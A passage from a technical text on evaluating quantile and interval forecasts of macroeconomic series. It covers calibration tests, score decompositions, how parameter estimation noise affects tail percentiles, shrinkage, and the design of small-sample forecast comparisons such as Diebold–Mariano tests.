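Many forecasters check intervals instead of single percentiles. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) place intervals around the IMF's forecasts of growth and inflation, with widths taken from the IMF's past errors. An 80 percent interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Coverage from 2013 to 2023 was close to its target for their method and for the time-series models they compared it with. But coverage can be on target when both ends of the interval are wrong,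 for example when 18 percent of outcomes are below an 80 percent interval and 2 percent are above it.

The interval score that Becker and colleagues use partly fills the gap. For an 80 percent interval, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. This equals ten times the sum of the quantile scores at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The total can hide opposite results at the two tails, and it would rank B above A. But Becker and colleagues also divide it into width, misses below the interval and misses above it. In forecasts of next year's growth, misses below the interval made up the largest part of the score for every method, and years such as 2020 had a large effect.

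Errors can cancel over time as well as between centre and spread. A forecast 10th percentile that is too high in calm quarters and too low in turbulent ones may still have 10 percent of outcomes below it. An analyst can detect this by running a quantile regression of outcomes on the forecasts. If the forecasts are right on average at every level they take, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Statisticians call such forecasts autocalibrated, meaning that a user can take them at face value. A slope below 1 means the forecasts move too much.

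Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, turn this into a single test for several percentiles and horizons. They run one regression for each combination and sum the squared deviations of the intercepts from 0 and the slopes from 1. They get critical values by repeating the calculation on samples built from randomly drawn blocks of consecutive quarters or months, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring periods. The joint test guards against choosing the percentile at which a model happens to look good. It also avoids the extra false rejections of separate tests. With three independent tests at the 5 percent level, at least one would reject a perfect model 14 percent of the time.

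When the test rejects, the size of each squared deviation indicates where the forecasts fail. Fosten and colleagues applied it to quantile regressions that use financial conditions to forecast four US series. The test rejected autocalibration for the set as a whole, but only the inflation forecasts failed, while those for industrial production and employment growth passed. Calibration was also worse at the most extreme percentile. In a separate application to daily stock returns, they found that forecasts from a GARCH model understated risk in calm periods and overstated it in stressful ones, which is the kind of error that cancels over time.

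### Splitting the score

In the recession example, coverage favours the wrong model. The volatility model's coverage at the three percentiles is 19, 64 and 95 percent, and the steady model's is 15, 53 and 90 percent, closer to target at all three. A decomposition of the quantile score measures calibration and information separately:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The calculation needs three average scores over the same quarters. The first is the score of the original forecasts. The second is the score after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the fitted value from a quantile regression of outcomes on forecasts. The third is the score of a constant forecast equal to the unconditional quantile of outcomes in the evaluation sample. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score, or the improvement from recalibrating. Discrimination is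 the constant's score minus the recalibrated score, and it measures how much information the forecasts contain once their biases are removed. Uncertainty is the constant's score, which is the same for every model.

Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative if the regression minimises the same quantile score. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would leave the forecasts unchanged, and a slope of 0 would replace them with a constant, so the best fit can't score worse than the original forecasts or a constant.

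For models A and B, discrimination is zero because each model's forecast is the same every quarter. The whole gap between them at the 10th percentile is miscalibration, and shifting B's percentile by a constant would close it. The other pair looks different. The entries are rounded, so some rows are off by 0.001.

| Model and percentile | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
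| Steady, 10th | 0.009 | 0 | 0.262 | 0.272 |
| Volatility, 10th | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
| Steady, 90th | 0.000 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Volatility, 90th | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.195 | 0.213 |

At the 10th percentile, the volatility model is less well calibrated than the steady model and wins only because it discriminates better. Recalibration would lower its score to 0.193, while the steady model could get no lower than 0.262. At the 90th percentile there is hardly anything to discriminate, so the volatility model's biases determine the result.

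The volatility model has a small positive discrimination figure at the 90th percentile, 0.002, even though its forecasts move in the wrong direction. They rise in recessions, when the true 90th percentile falls, and the regression produces the positive figure by giving them a negative slope. Discrimination measures whether forecasts contain a signal, even if they move opposite to the outcome, so the sign of the slope is worth checking too.

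Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, recalibrate with a step function that cannot decrease, which rules out negative slopes and allows for curved relationships. They also subtract miscalibration from discrimination and divide the result by uncertainty to get a measure of fit like the R² of an ordinary regression. In a forecast comparison, this ratio is the skill score against the unconditional quantile. Here it is 0.10 for the volatility model and −0.04 for the steady one.

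A flexible recalibration can fit noise, which lowers the recalibrated score and so inflates both miscalibration and discrimination. The risk is greatest in the tails of short samples, since 134 quarters contain only about 13 outcomes below the 10th percentile. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, prefer a straight line for this reason and because it lets them test whether two models differ in either component.

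Their data on stock index futures contain a case of good calibration without skill. They forecast the 1st percentile of daily returns for 3,617 days from 2008 to 2021. Historical simulation uses the 1st percentile of returns over the past 250 days, a rolling version of the unconditional quantile. The HAR model predicts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month.

| Model | Calibration test, p-value | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
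|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

Of the three models, only historical simulation passes the calibration test, but its score is 27 percent worse than that of HAR, which fails. Dimitriadis and Puke point out that calibration is much easier to achieve with forecasts that barely move than with forecasts that vary a lot.

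The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual comparison of average scores, is not enough to test for a difference in discrimination. The estimated discrimination component cannot be negative, so its sampling distribution is lopsided when the true value is zero and approximately normal otherwise. Two models can discriminate equally well because neither has any information or because both have the same positive amount. Dimitriadis and Puke's test is conservative because it rejects equality only if the data are inconsistent with both possibilities.

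Testing calibration and discrimination separately can reveal differences that the total score obscures. Dimitriadis and Puke reexamined the professional and household inflation forecasts that Patton and Ehm et al. had compared, using 154 quarters up to the end of 2020. The differences in squared error (p = 0.284) and calibration were not significant. The professionals' forecasts discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037), and the test could not reject the hypothesis that the households' forecasts had no discrimination. These are forecasts of the mean, so the result does not carry over directly to the 10th percentile. The sample also ends before the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

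In simulations of percentile forecasts with 500 observations, the new test detected a difference between two models that differed only in discrimination more often than the Diebold–Mariano test did, and its advantage was larger at extreme percentiles. But both tests were less powerful toward the tails, and quarterly macroeconomic samples are usually much shorter than 500. With 134 quarters, an insignificant difference in discrimination at the 10th percentile is weak evidence that a win there was luck.

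## What extra parameters cost in the tails

A forecaster who adds a predictor to a model has to estimate its coefficient, and the error in that estimate raises the quantile score. For linear quantile regression, the forecaster can calculate this increase in advance. With normal errors, the percentage increase is nearly twice as large at the 10th percentile as at the median, which is one reason a richer model can do better than a simpler one on mean error but worse in the tails.

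### The price of a noisy percentile

Let q be the true percentile, q̂ an estimate of it and f the density of outcomes at q. As in the previous section, the cost of a small error is

increase in expected score ≈ ½f × (q̂ − q)².

Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, give the exact version, which replaces ½f with a weighted average of the density between the estimate and the true percentile. This average differs from ½f by at most a sixth of the error times the steepest slope of the density. In the earlier example, with mean growth of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the approximate score is 0.395 for a forecast one point off in either direction. The exact scores are 0.405 for the high forecast and 0.386 for the low one, so the differences largely cancel if errors in both directions are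 equally likely.

In a sample of n independent outcomes, the typical size of (q̂ − q)² is about τ(1 − τ)/(nf²), the variance of the estimated percentile. The share of outcomes below the true percentile has a variance of τ(1 − τ)/n, and dividing an error in that share by f converts it into an error in the percentile. The error is larger where outcomes are sparse because the estimate has to move further to take in a few more of them. Arellano (2009) points out in *Quantile methods* that the two parts of this formula have opposite effects toward the tails, where τ(1 − τ) falls, making the estimate more precise, and f falls, making it less precise. The fall in f usually outweighs the fall in τ(1 − τ). For a standard normal variable, the variance times n is 1.6 at the median, 2.9 at the 10th percentile and 4.5 at the 5th.

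Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, derived the large-sample distribution of the coefficients when the percentile depends on predictors. Suppose the regression has k coefficients, including the intercept, and the distribution of the errors is the same whatever the predictors. The variance of the fitted percentile, averaged over the sample, is then k times as large as before. Multiplying it by ½f gives an average increase in the score of

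τ(1 − τ)k/(2nf).

For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the density at the percentile is φ(z)/σ and the expected score of the true percentile is σφ(z). Dividing the increase by that score gives

relative increase ≈ τ(1 − τ)k/(2nφ(z)²).

The figures don't depend on the standard deviation, so the same ones apply to growth, inflation and unemployment. Those below are for 160 quarters (40 years) of data.

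| Coefficients | Median | 10th or 90th percentile | 5th or 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| 30 | 14.7% | 27.4% | 41.9% |

With ten coefficients, estimation error raises the quantile score at the 10th percentile by more than the 5 percent gap that often separates two models in published tables. The increase is proportional to k/n, the number of coefficients divided by the sample size, so doubling the coefficients has the same effect as halving the sample.

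These are large-sample approximations that assume independent errors. Forecasts of average growth over four quarters violate that assumption because consecutive outcomes share three of their four quarters. A sample of 160 quarters contains only 40 averages that don't overlap, so extra parameters probably reduce forecast accuracy for such a target more than the table suggests.

Estimation noise also distorts coverage. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied linear quantile regression in the most favourable setting, with a correctly specified model and normally distributed predictors. They proved that at a level τ above one half, the share of new outcomes below the forecast is about

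τ − (τ − ½)d/n,

where d is the number of slopes. With ten observations per slope, a nominal 90th percentile has 86 percent of outcomes below it. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the errors, and it holds in mirror image for low percentiles. With nine slopes and 160 quarters, about 12.3 percent of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile forecast and 87.8 percent below the 90th.

Noise in the estimated slopes causes this by making some forecasts too high and others too low. At the 10th percentile the density rises toward the centre, so a forecast that is too high adds more outcomes below it than an equally low one removes. Overall, more than 10 percent of outcomes fall below the forecasts, which in a coverage check looks the same as a spread about 9 percent too narrow. An analyst who finds this pattern in a quantile regression with many predictors should suspect the number of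 coefficients before concluding that the model understates volatility. Bai and colleagues show that when slopes outnumber observations, the fit can pass through every data point, and coverage on new data ends up near 50 percent whatever the intended level.

### What an assumed shape saves

Quantile regression estimates each percentile separately, and the position of the 10th depends mostly on the outcomes near it. A normal regression instead estimates the centre by least squares from all the outcomes, adds one standard deviation, and computes every percentile as the centre plus z standard deviations. The variance of the estimated centre, averaged over the sample, is σ²k/n. The estimated standard deviation has a variance of about σ²/(2n), and its error is independent of the error in the centre. The variance of the percentile is therefore σ²(k + z²/2)/n, and the same steps as before give

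relative increase ≈ (k + z²/2)/(2n).

With ten coefficients and 160 quarters, estimation error raises the expected quantile score by 3.1 percent at the median, 3.4 percent at the 10th percentile and 3.5 percent at the 5th. The increase is only slightly larger in the tails because the only additional error there comes from estimating a single standard deviation. At the 10th percentile, quantile regression would need about 430 quarters to reduce its increase from 9.1 percent to 3.4 percent.

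The simpler model's advantage depends on its assumed shape being close to the true one, and some mistakes about shape matter much more than others. If the errors follow the fat-tailed t-distribution from the previous section, a normal model with the correct mean and standard deviation puts the 10th percentile slightly too low, which raises the expected score by less than 1 percent.

A changing spread is more serious. Suppose the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation is 1 in nine quarters out of ten and 2 in the tenth. A model with a single variance always forecasts −1.46, which is too low in calm quarters and too high in turbulent ones. Its expected score is 4.7 percent worse than that of a forecaster who knows the state. With ten coefficients, assuming a shape reduces noise by 5.7 percentage points, so the assumption may still be worthwhile. With three coefficients the reduction is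 only 1.5 points, and a quantile regression with a predictor that tracks turbulence should do better. The reduction also shrinks as the sample grows, but the 4.7 percent loss does not. GARCH models are a compromise between these options and need only a few more parameters.

Further out in the tail, forecasts depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution, so a mistake about that shape matters more. The method of *Vulnerable Growth* fits a skewed t-distribution to percentiles from quantile regressions that are linear in financial conditions. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, prove that these two steps are inconsistent with each other unless the distribution's degrees of freedom, which determine how fat the tail is, stay the same whatever the financial conditions. If they do, then far enough out, expected shortfall becomes a fixed multiple of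 the percentile and adds no information about when the tail is unusually bad. Their alternative lets the fatness of the tail depend on the predictors, and in their simulations it forecast extreme percentiles more accurately. But it estimates that dependence from the lowest tenth of outcomes, which is only 16 observations in a sample of 160 quarters.

### Too few outcomes in the tail

The noise formulas for quantile regression assume that the estimates are approximately normally distributed, and this approximation is poor when too few outcomes fall in the tail. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, give a rule of thumb based on τT/k, where T is the number of observations. Suppose the predictors are k yes-or-no indicators that split the sample into equal groups. Each coefficient is then the τ-quantile of one group's outcomes, and τT/k is the number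 of outcomes in that group that fall below it.

Ordinary quantile regression becomes unreliable when τT/k is below about 15 to 20. This threshold comes from simulations with continuous predictors in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), where the normal approximation performed as well as one based on extreme-value theory once τT/k reached that range. Below it, the estimates can be biased and their distribution skewed. Chernozhukov's earlier article, *Extremal quantile regression*, gives an example with 500 observations at the 2.5th percentile (τT = 12.5), in which the normal approximation did not capture the asymmetry or fat tails in the distributions of the estimated intercept and slope.

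Macroeconomic samples fall far short of the threshold. For a typical growth-at-risk regression, with three regressors and 40 years of quarterly data, Carriero and colleagues calculate a value of about 2.7 at the 5th percentile. At the 10th percentile the value is 5.3, and raising it to 15 would take 450 quarters of data, more than a century. With ten coefficients, the value at the 10th percentile is 1.6, and with thirty it is about 0.5. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that estimates can be very inaccurate when the value is below 1, so the 27.4 percent in the table is only a rough estimate of how much the extra parameters worsen the forecast.

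Counting coefficients can also make a regression look safer than it is. If a financial crisis indicator equals one in 2 percent of quarters, its coefficient depends on about three of the 160 quarters, even if the regression has few other predictors. The relevant value for that coefficient is τT/50, or 0.3 at the 10th percentile.

The rule is mainly about inference, and a low value doesn't prove the forecasts are bad. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that, for daily returns on Citigroup stock, the usual confidence intervals were often too narrow in the tails, especially below the 5th percentile. When Carriero and colleagues applied the extreme-value bias corrections to their macroeconomic regressions, some coefficients changed but the forecasts remained very similar, though they caution that the effect could be larger further into the tails. A τT/k of 3 is therefore a good reason to distrust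 the standard errors and consider shrinkage, but a weak reason to reject a model with good out-of-sample scores.

### Signal against noise

The quantity τ(1 − τ) is the same at the 10th and 90th percentiles, and so is the density of a symmetric distribution. Estimating ten coefficients therefore raises the expected quantile score by 9.1 percent at both. This estimation noise can explain why a simpler model wins in both tails and loses at the median. Suppose predictors shift only the centre of a normal distribution, and compare a ten-coefficient quantile regression with the unconditional quantile on 160 quarters. The two score equally when the predictors explain about 8 percent of the variance of outcomes at the median, 14 percent at the 10th and 90th percentiles, and 21 percent at the 5th and 95th. If the predictors explain 10 percent, the regression wins at the median and loses in both tails.

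But estimation noise alone cannot explain why a simpler model would win only at the lower tail. Unless the result comes from luck or offsetting biases, the lower tail must either have a thinner density than the upper tail or move less predictably.

A thinner density has a modest effect. In a distribution made of two half-normal pieces, with a spread of 1.5 below the peak and 1 above it, the density is about a quarter lower at the 10th percentile than at the 90th, so estimating ten coefficients adds 34 percent more to the score at the 10th. But the longer tail also raises the score of a perfect forecast. Relative to that score, the increase is 9.7 percent at the 10th percentile and 8.4 percent at the 90th. A gap of 1.3 points could decide a close contest but would rarely turn a clear win into a clear loss.

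Differences in predictable movement can be much larger. If a predictor changes both the mean and the standard deviation of an outcome, its slope at a given percentile is

(effect on the mean) + z × (effect on the standard deviation).

Suppose monthly changes in the unemployment rate, measured in units of their usual standard deviation, respond to an index of financial stress. When stress rises by one standard deviation, the mean change rises by 0.3 and the standard deviation of the changes rises by 0.2. The slope is 0.56 at the 90th percentile, 0.30 at the median and 0.04 at the 10th percentile, because there the higher mean and the wider spread almost cancel.

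A forecaster who uses a constant ignores this movement, and by the ½f formula the relative loss is about half the squared slope. A richer model could recover this loss, which is the signal. A quantile regression that includes the stress index and eight irrelevant predictors, again with 160 observations, has nine more coefficients than the constant, and the loss from estimating them is the noise.

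| Percentile of unemployment changes | Signal | Noise | Net gain from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.1% | 8.2% | −8.1 |
| Median | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.1 |
| 90th | 15.5% | 8.2% | 7.3 |

The constant wins at the lower tail, loses at the upper tail and roughly ties at the median, even though the noise is the same in both tails. The figures leave out the small effect of the changing spread on the noise.

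For GDP growth, as in the earlier recession example, the two effects reinforce each other at the 10th percentile and work against each other at the 90th. On this account, the unconditional quantile should be hard to beat at the benign tails, which are the lower tail of unemployment and the upper tail of growth. A simple model's win at the lower tail of growth would need a different explanation. Perhaps the simple model already includes the predictor that matters, so the richer model adds little but noise.

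Forecasts of monthly changes in US unemployment by Chi and colleagues fit this account. With essentially no shrinkage, one of their models, a linear quantile regression on 130 predictors, scores worse than the unconditional quantile by the following percentages.

| Percentile | 5th | 10th | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1999 | 40 | 25 | 19 | 11 | 11 | 18 | 33 |
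| From 2000 | 73 | 61 | 28 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 28 |

In both periods the losses are larger toward the extremes than in the middle, as the noise formula predicts. From 2000 on they are also far larger at the lower percentiles than at the upper ones, probably because the predictors contain a signal about rising unemployment that offsets much of the noise, but little signal about falling unemployment. Chi and colleagues reach the same conclusion, writing that for the lower percentiles "variance reduction dominates". A thinner density can't explain the larger losses at the lower percentiles, because the longer tail of unemployment changes is the upper one. The score of the unconditional quantile over the same period is 25 percent higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th, so noise alone should have done slightly more harm at the upper percentiles.

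The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Before 2000 the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 7 points, and afterwards it was 54. The later figure for the 90th percentile also has a standard error of about 13 points. The later period includes the jump in unemployment in the spring of 2020, which may strongly affect scores at the top of the distribution.

### How shrinkage shifts the balance

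A forecaster doesn't have to choose between all ten coefficients and none. Suppose the forecaster multiplies every slope in the unemployment example by a factor s between 0 and 1. The forecasts then miss a share 1 − s of the true movement and contain a share s of the noise. Because costs depend on squared errors, the total is

(1 − s)² × signal + s² × noise.

Setting s to 0 gives the constant, with the whole signal as its cost, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary regression, with the whole noise as its cost. The best choice is

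s = signal/(signal + noise),

and the cost that remains is signal × noise/(signal + noise), which is smaller than either one alone.

At the 90th percentile the best shrinkage factor is 0.65, which leaves a loss of 5.4 percent, compared with 8.2 for the unshrunk regression and 15.5 for the constant. At the median the best factor is 0.50 and the remaining loss is 2.2 percent, so a shrunk regression clearly beats both models that tied before. At the 10th percentile the best factor is 0.01, which makes the shrunk regression almost identical to the constant. Shrinkage can thus keep the richer model from doing worse than the constant at the lower tail, but it cannot make it do better where there is no signal.

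Multiplying all the slopes by s multiplies the variance of the fitted forecasts by s², so s² equals the complexity index r that Chi and colleagues use. In the example, the best r is 0.43 at the 90th percentile and almost 0 at the 10th. In Chi and colleagues' unemployment forecasts, the best r was about 0.2 to 0.4 for the upper percentiles and 0 to 0.2 for the lower ones. The example has far fewer predictors, so the close match in the numbers is partly a coincidence, but in both cases the best r is higher in the upper tail.

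In practice, penalties and priors don't shrink every slope by the same factor, and they can pull slopes toward targets other than zero. How well they work depends on how close the targets are to the true slopes. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) shows this for forecasts of the mean. In large samples, the forecast error added by estimating the coefficients depends on the size of the penalty relative to the sample and on the distance between the true coefficients and their targets. In the example above, zero is a good target for the slopes at the 10th percentile of unemployment but a poor one for the slope on the stress index at the 90th.

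A forecaster can also reduce noise by using more data. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) pools quarterly data from 33 countries. Pooling lowered the tail loss of one-quarter-ahead growth-at-risk forecasts by about 34 percent compared with estimating each country separately. Pooling is also a form of shrinkage if it pulls each country's coefficients toward common values, and it helps only to the extent that the countries are alike.

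Forecasters don't know the signal and the noise in advance, so they choose the amount of shrinkage from past scores or let a prior determine it. Carriero and colleagues find that shrinkage generally improves tail forecasts of US macroeconomic variables. Choosing the amount is harder in the tails, because few past outcomes fall there to test a penalty against. The best penalty also differs between percentiles, because both the signal and the noise do. However, tuning each percentile separately makes the forecasts more likely to cross, for example with the 10th percentile above the 25th.

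## Designing a comparison that a small sample can support

Forecasters use past scores to choose between models and to set the amount of shrinkage, and a few bad quarters can decide which model scores best in the lower tail. Suppose two forecasters issue constant 10th-percentile forecasts of −1 and −2 for 20 quarters, and no outcome falls between them. Each outcome above both forecasts adds 0.1 more to the −2 forecaster's loss than to the other's, and each outcome below both adds 0.9 more to the −1 forecaster's loss. The last two columns give the probability of each result if quarters are independent and the chance of an outcome below both forecasts is 10 or 15 percent.

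| Outcomes below both | Result in total score | Probability if the chance is 10% | Probability if the chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 wins by 2.0 | 12% | 4% |
| 1 | −1 wins by 1.0 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | Tie | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | −2 wins by 1.0 | 19% | 24% |
| 4 or more | −2 wins by 2.0 or more | 13% | 35% |

If the chance is 10 percent, both numbers are correct 10th percentiles and the forecasts are equally good, yet one of them wins 71 percent of the time. If the chance is 15 percent, −2 is the better forecast but loses 18 percent of the time, and it would still lose about 5 percent of the time over 134 quarters. The Italian comparison by Boeck and colleagues has 50 test quarters, so about five outcomes should fall below a correct 10th percentile.

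### Estimation window

The forecaster can estimate the model on all past quarters (an expanding window) or drop the oldest quarter whenever a new one arrives (a rolling window). A rolling window lets the estimates adjust to changes in the economy, but they rest on fewer tail outcomes. A rolling window of 40 quarters contains only about four outcomes below the 10th percentile. By the formula in the previous section, estimating three coefficients on 40 quarters raises the 10th-percentile score by about 11 percent, four times the increase with 160 quarters. A short window therefore favours the simpler model, whose advantage may disappear with more data.

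In *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, Amburgey and McCracken (2022) compared 60 versions of a quantile regression for US growth. They varied the predictors, the type of window and its initial length (30, 60 or 90 quarters). Rolling windows usually gave significantly worse scores in the lower tail, but tended to do better in the upper tail for forecasts one quarter ahead.

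Versions with longer initial windows also had better lower-tail scores, but this result is harder to interpret. With 90 initial quarters, the first forecast dates from late 1995, so those versions were not scored on the recession of 1990–91. A fair comparison scores every model on the same quarters.

Carriero and colleagues used an expanding window for their main results and repeated the comparison with two rolling windows, one of 40 quarters and one as long as the first estimation sample. Most of their conclusions held. They left the regressions with 29 predictors out of this check because the samples were too small for so many predictors.

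### Data as first published or as later revised

Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first estimate, so today's series contains information that no forecaster had at the time. Financial conditions indices have a similar problem. The Chicago Fed uses a statistical model to estimate its National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI) from 105 series, and new data change the estimates for past weeks. Some of those series, such as the ratio of corporate debt to GDP, also depend on GDP.

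The Chicago Fed's archive of past versions of the index starts only in May 2011. Amburgey and McCracken rebuilt 1,220 weekly versions going back to January 1988, using 92 of the 105 series. For the week of June 2, 2000, the rebuilt index was 0.51, which indicates tighter conditions than average, while the 2021 version gives −0.06. The real-time values have a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the revised values, because the model can smooth past values once it has later data.

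On average, the choice of version made little difference to the lower-tail results. Adding either version of the index lowered scores at the 5th and 10th percentiles by about 30 percent or more.

The real-time and revised versions of the index differed more before recessions. At the 5th percentile, adding the real-time index to a regression with lagged growth alone improved forecasts up to about a year ahead, while adding the revised index made them worse at every horizon. The result for the revised index depends heavily on the 1990–91 recession. Without forecasts made before 1992, the revised index helped one, two and four quarters ahead. The pre-recession comparison is also weaker evidence than the full-sample scores because it selects quarters by whether a recession followed.

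The forecaster must also choose which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. Amburgey and McCracken used the first release of GDP and got comparable results with the third estimate and with the August 2021 version of the data. If old versions of the predictors are unavailable, the forecaster can still report results for several versions of the outcome as an easy check.

### Separate periods for tuning and testing

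Tuning a model on the test period can make it look much better than it is. Suppose a forecaster tries ten penalties that are all exactly as good as the benchmark, and the measured gain of each has an independent sampling error of 3 percent. The best of the ten will appear to beat the benchmark by 4.6 percent on average. Different settings of the same model usually produce similar errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

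Chi and colleagues avoid this by keeping their settings fixed after 1999. Carriero and colleagues choose the ridge penalty again at every forecast date by minimising the quantile score up to that date. This uses new data as it arrives, but the penalty can change a lot from one date to the next when there are few tail outcomes. With either method, the tuning must include every choice the forecaster made by looking at scores, including the list of predictors and the length of the window.

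If a paper doesn't state the tuning period, a reader can check whether the gain shrinks once the settings are frozen and applied to later quarters. A change in the economy can also shrink the gain, so a smaller gain is a reason to check the code rather than proof of a mistake.

### Horizon

The horizon should match the decision the forecast serves, but longer horizons leave less independent evidence. They also make it easy to use future data by accident. At the end of 2007, someone forecasting average growth over the next four quarters knows the outcomes only of forecasts made by the end of 2006. Estimating the regression on every row through 2007 would use growth in 2008, which the model is supposed to predict.

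Rankings can also change with the horizon, so a comparison at one horizon is weak support for a claim about another. Carriero and colleagues forecast 1, 4 and 12 quarters ahead and found that the gains from shrinkage generally grew with the horizon, except in the regression with only two predictors.

### Benchmarks

Every comparison should include the unconditional quantile, a forecast that uses no predictors, because beating a poor model proves little. For unemployment changes from 2000 on, for example, a model could score a third better than Chi and colleagues' unshrunk regression at the 10th percentile and still score worse than the unconditional quantile.

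The forecaster should compute this benchmark from data available at each forecast date. The constant in the earlier score decomposition was the percentile of the test sample, which nobody could have known in advance, so it is too demanding a benchmark.

Benchmarks between the simplest and richest models help locate the source of a gain. Amburgey and McCracken used four sets of predictors: none, lagged growth, financial conditions, and both. Each step adds one predictor and leaves the estimation method unchanged, so a difference in scores can't come from a change of method.

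### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test for a difference in average scores in 1995. It works on the difference between two forecasts' scores in each quarter,

dₜ = (score of A) − (score of B),

and has four steps.

1. Compute the average difference d̄ over the n test quarters. A positive value favours B.
2. Estimate the variance of the differences, allowing for correlation between nearby quarters. If γⱼ is the covariance between differences j quarters apart, this long-run variance is V = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + … + wₘγₘ), with weights w chosen by the analyst.
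3. Divide the average by its standard error, which gives DM = d̄ / √(V/n).
4. Multiply DM by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n], where h is the horizon in quarters, and compare the result with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed this correction in 1997 because the original test rejects too often in small samples.

The correction is minor for one-quarter forecasts. For four-quarter forecasts it multiplies the statistic by 0.95 with 70 test quarters and by 0.82 with 20.

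If three outcomes in the opening example fall below both forecasts and the quarters are independent, the average difference is 0.05 in favour of −2, with a standard error of 0.08. The corrected statistic is then only 0.6. The difference would be significant at the 5 percent level only if at least seven outcomes fell below both forecasts, whereas a correct forecast implies two.

The test can also fail in the other direction. If no outcome falls below either forecast, the forecast of −1 scores better by exactly 0.1 every quarter. The estimated variance is then zero and the statistic is infinite, even though a run of 20 quarters without a bad outcome has a 12 percent chance when the two forecasts are equally good. A very large statistic is therefore suspect when the test period contains almost no tail outcomes.

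### Overlapping horizons

When forecasts of four-quarter growth overlap, one recession can put several consecutive outcomes below the 10th percentile. Counting each outcome as separate evidence overstates how much evidence the sample contains.

If the score differences behave like four-quarter averages of independent numbers, their correlations are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three quarters. V is then four times γ₀, and the standard error is twice as large as for independent differences. By this calculation, 70 quarters carry as much information as 17.5 independent ones. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) give a similar figure, about 20, for the 70 overlapping targets in *Reading the Room with AI*.

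Giving every included covariance in V a weight of 1 is natural for overlapping forecasts, but the estimated variance is then often negative in small samples, which leaves no usable standard error. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show this in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*.

A common solution is to use Bartlett weights, which decline as the lag grows and prevent V from being negative. With three lags, the weights are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. In the example above, they give a V of 2.75γ₀ instead of 4γ₀, so the standard error is 17 percent too small and a true statistic of 1.7 appears as 2.0. Recomputing the statistic with a few more lags is a useful check on the result.

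### When one model contains the other

Many comparisons of simple and rich models are nested, meaning that the richer model becomes the simpler one when some coefficients are zero. If those coefficients really are zero, the two forecasts differ only because of estimation error, and without it dₜ would be zero in every quarter. The differences shrink as the estimation sample grows, and the usual normal approximation fails. Clark and McCracken derived the distributions that apply to nested models.

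Amburgey and McCracken show that for quantile regressions, predictable data revisions can make the test statistic normally distributed again, but with a different variance from the one in the usual test. In their simulations, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level should have rejected equal accuracy 5 percent of the time.

| Revisions to the outcome | Usual variance | Amburgey and McCracken's variance |
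|---|---|---|
| The same amount every quarter | Mostly rising to 20–50% in larger samples | 4–14% |
| Random, with little noise | 1–5% | 3–8% |
| Random, with much noise | Too high, and rising with sample size | 3–8% |

The simulations also produced a case in which the simpler model forecast better even though the extra predictor mattered. Revisions in that case were large and always in the same direction, so models estimated mostly on revised data made biased forecasts of the first release, and the bias hurt the richer model more. Amburgey and McCracken therefore recommend testing for a difference in either direction.

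*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) keeps estimation error in the comparison. The forecaster estimates both models on a rolling window of fixed length, so estimation error never disappears and the forecasts differ even when the larger model's extra coefficients are zero. The Diebold–Mariano statistic then works for nested models too, though not with an expanding window.

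Clark and McCracken's tests assess whether the extra predictor would have any value if its coefficient were known, while Giacomini and White's assess whether including it improves forecasts when the coefficient has to be estimated from a window of that length. A predictor can pass the first test and fail the second, especially in the tails, where estimation error reduces accuracy more. Giacomini and White's tests are therefore the relevant ones for choosing a forecasting model.

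An out-of-sample test may not be the best tool for the first question. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, points out that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that models can be compared with simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures.

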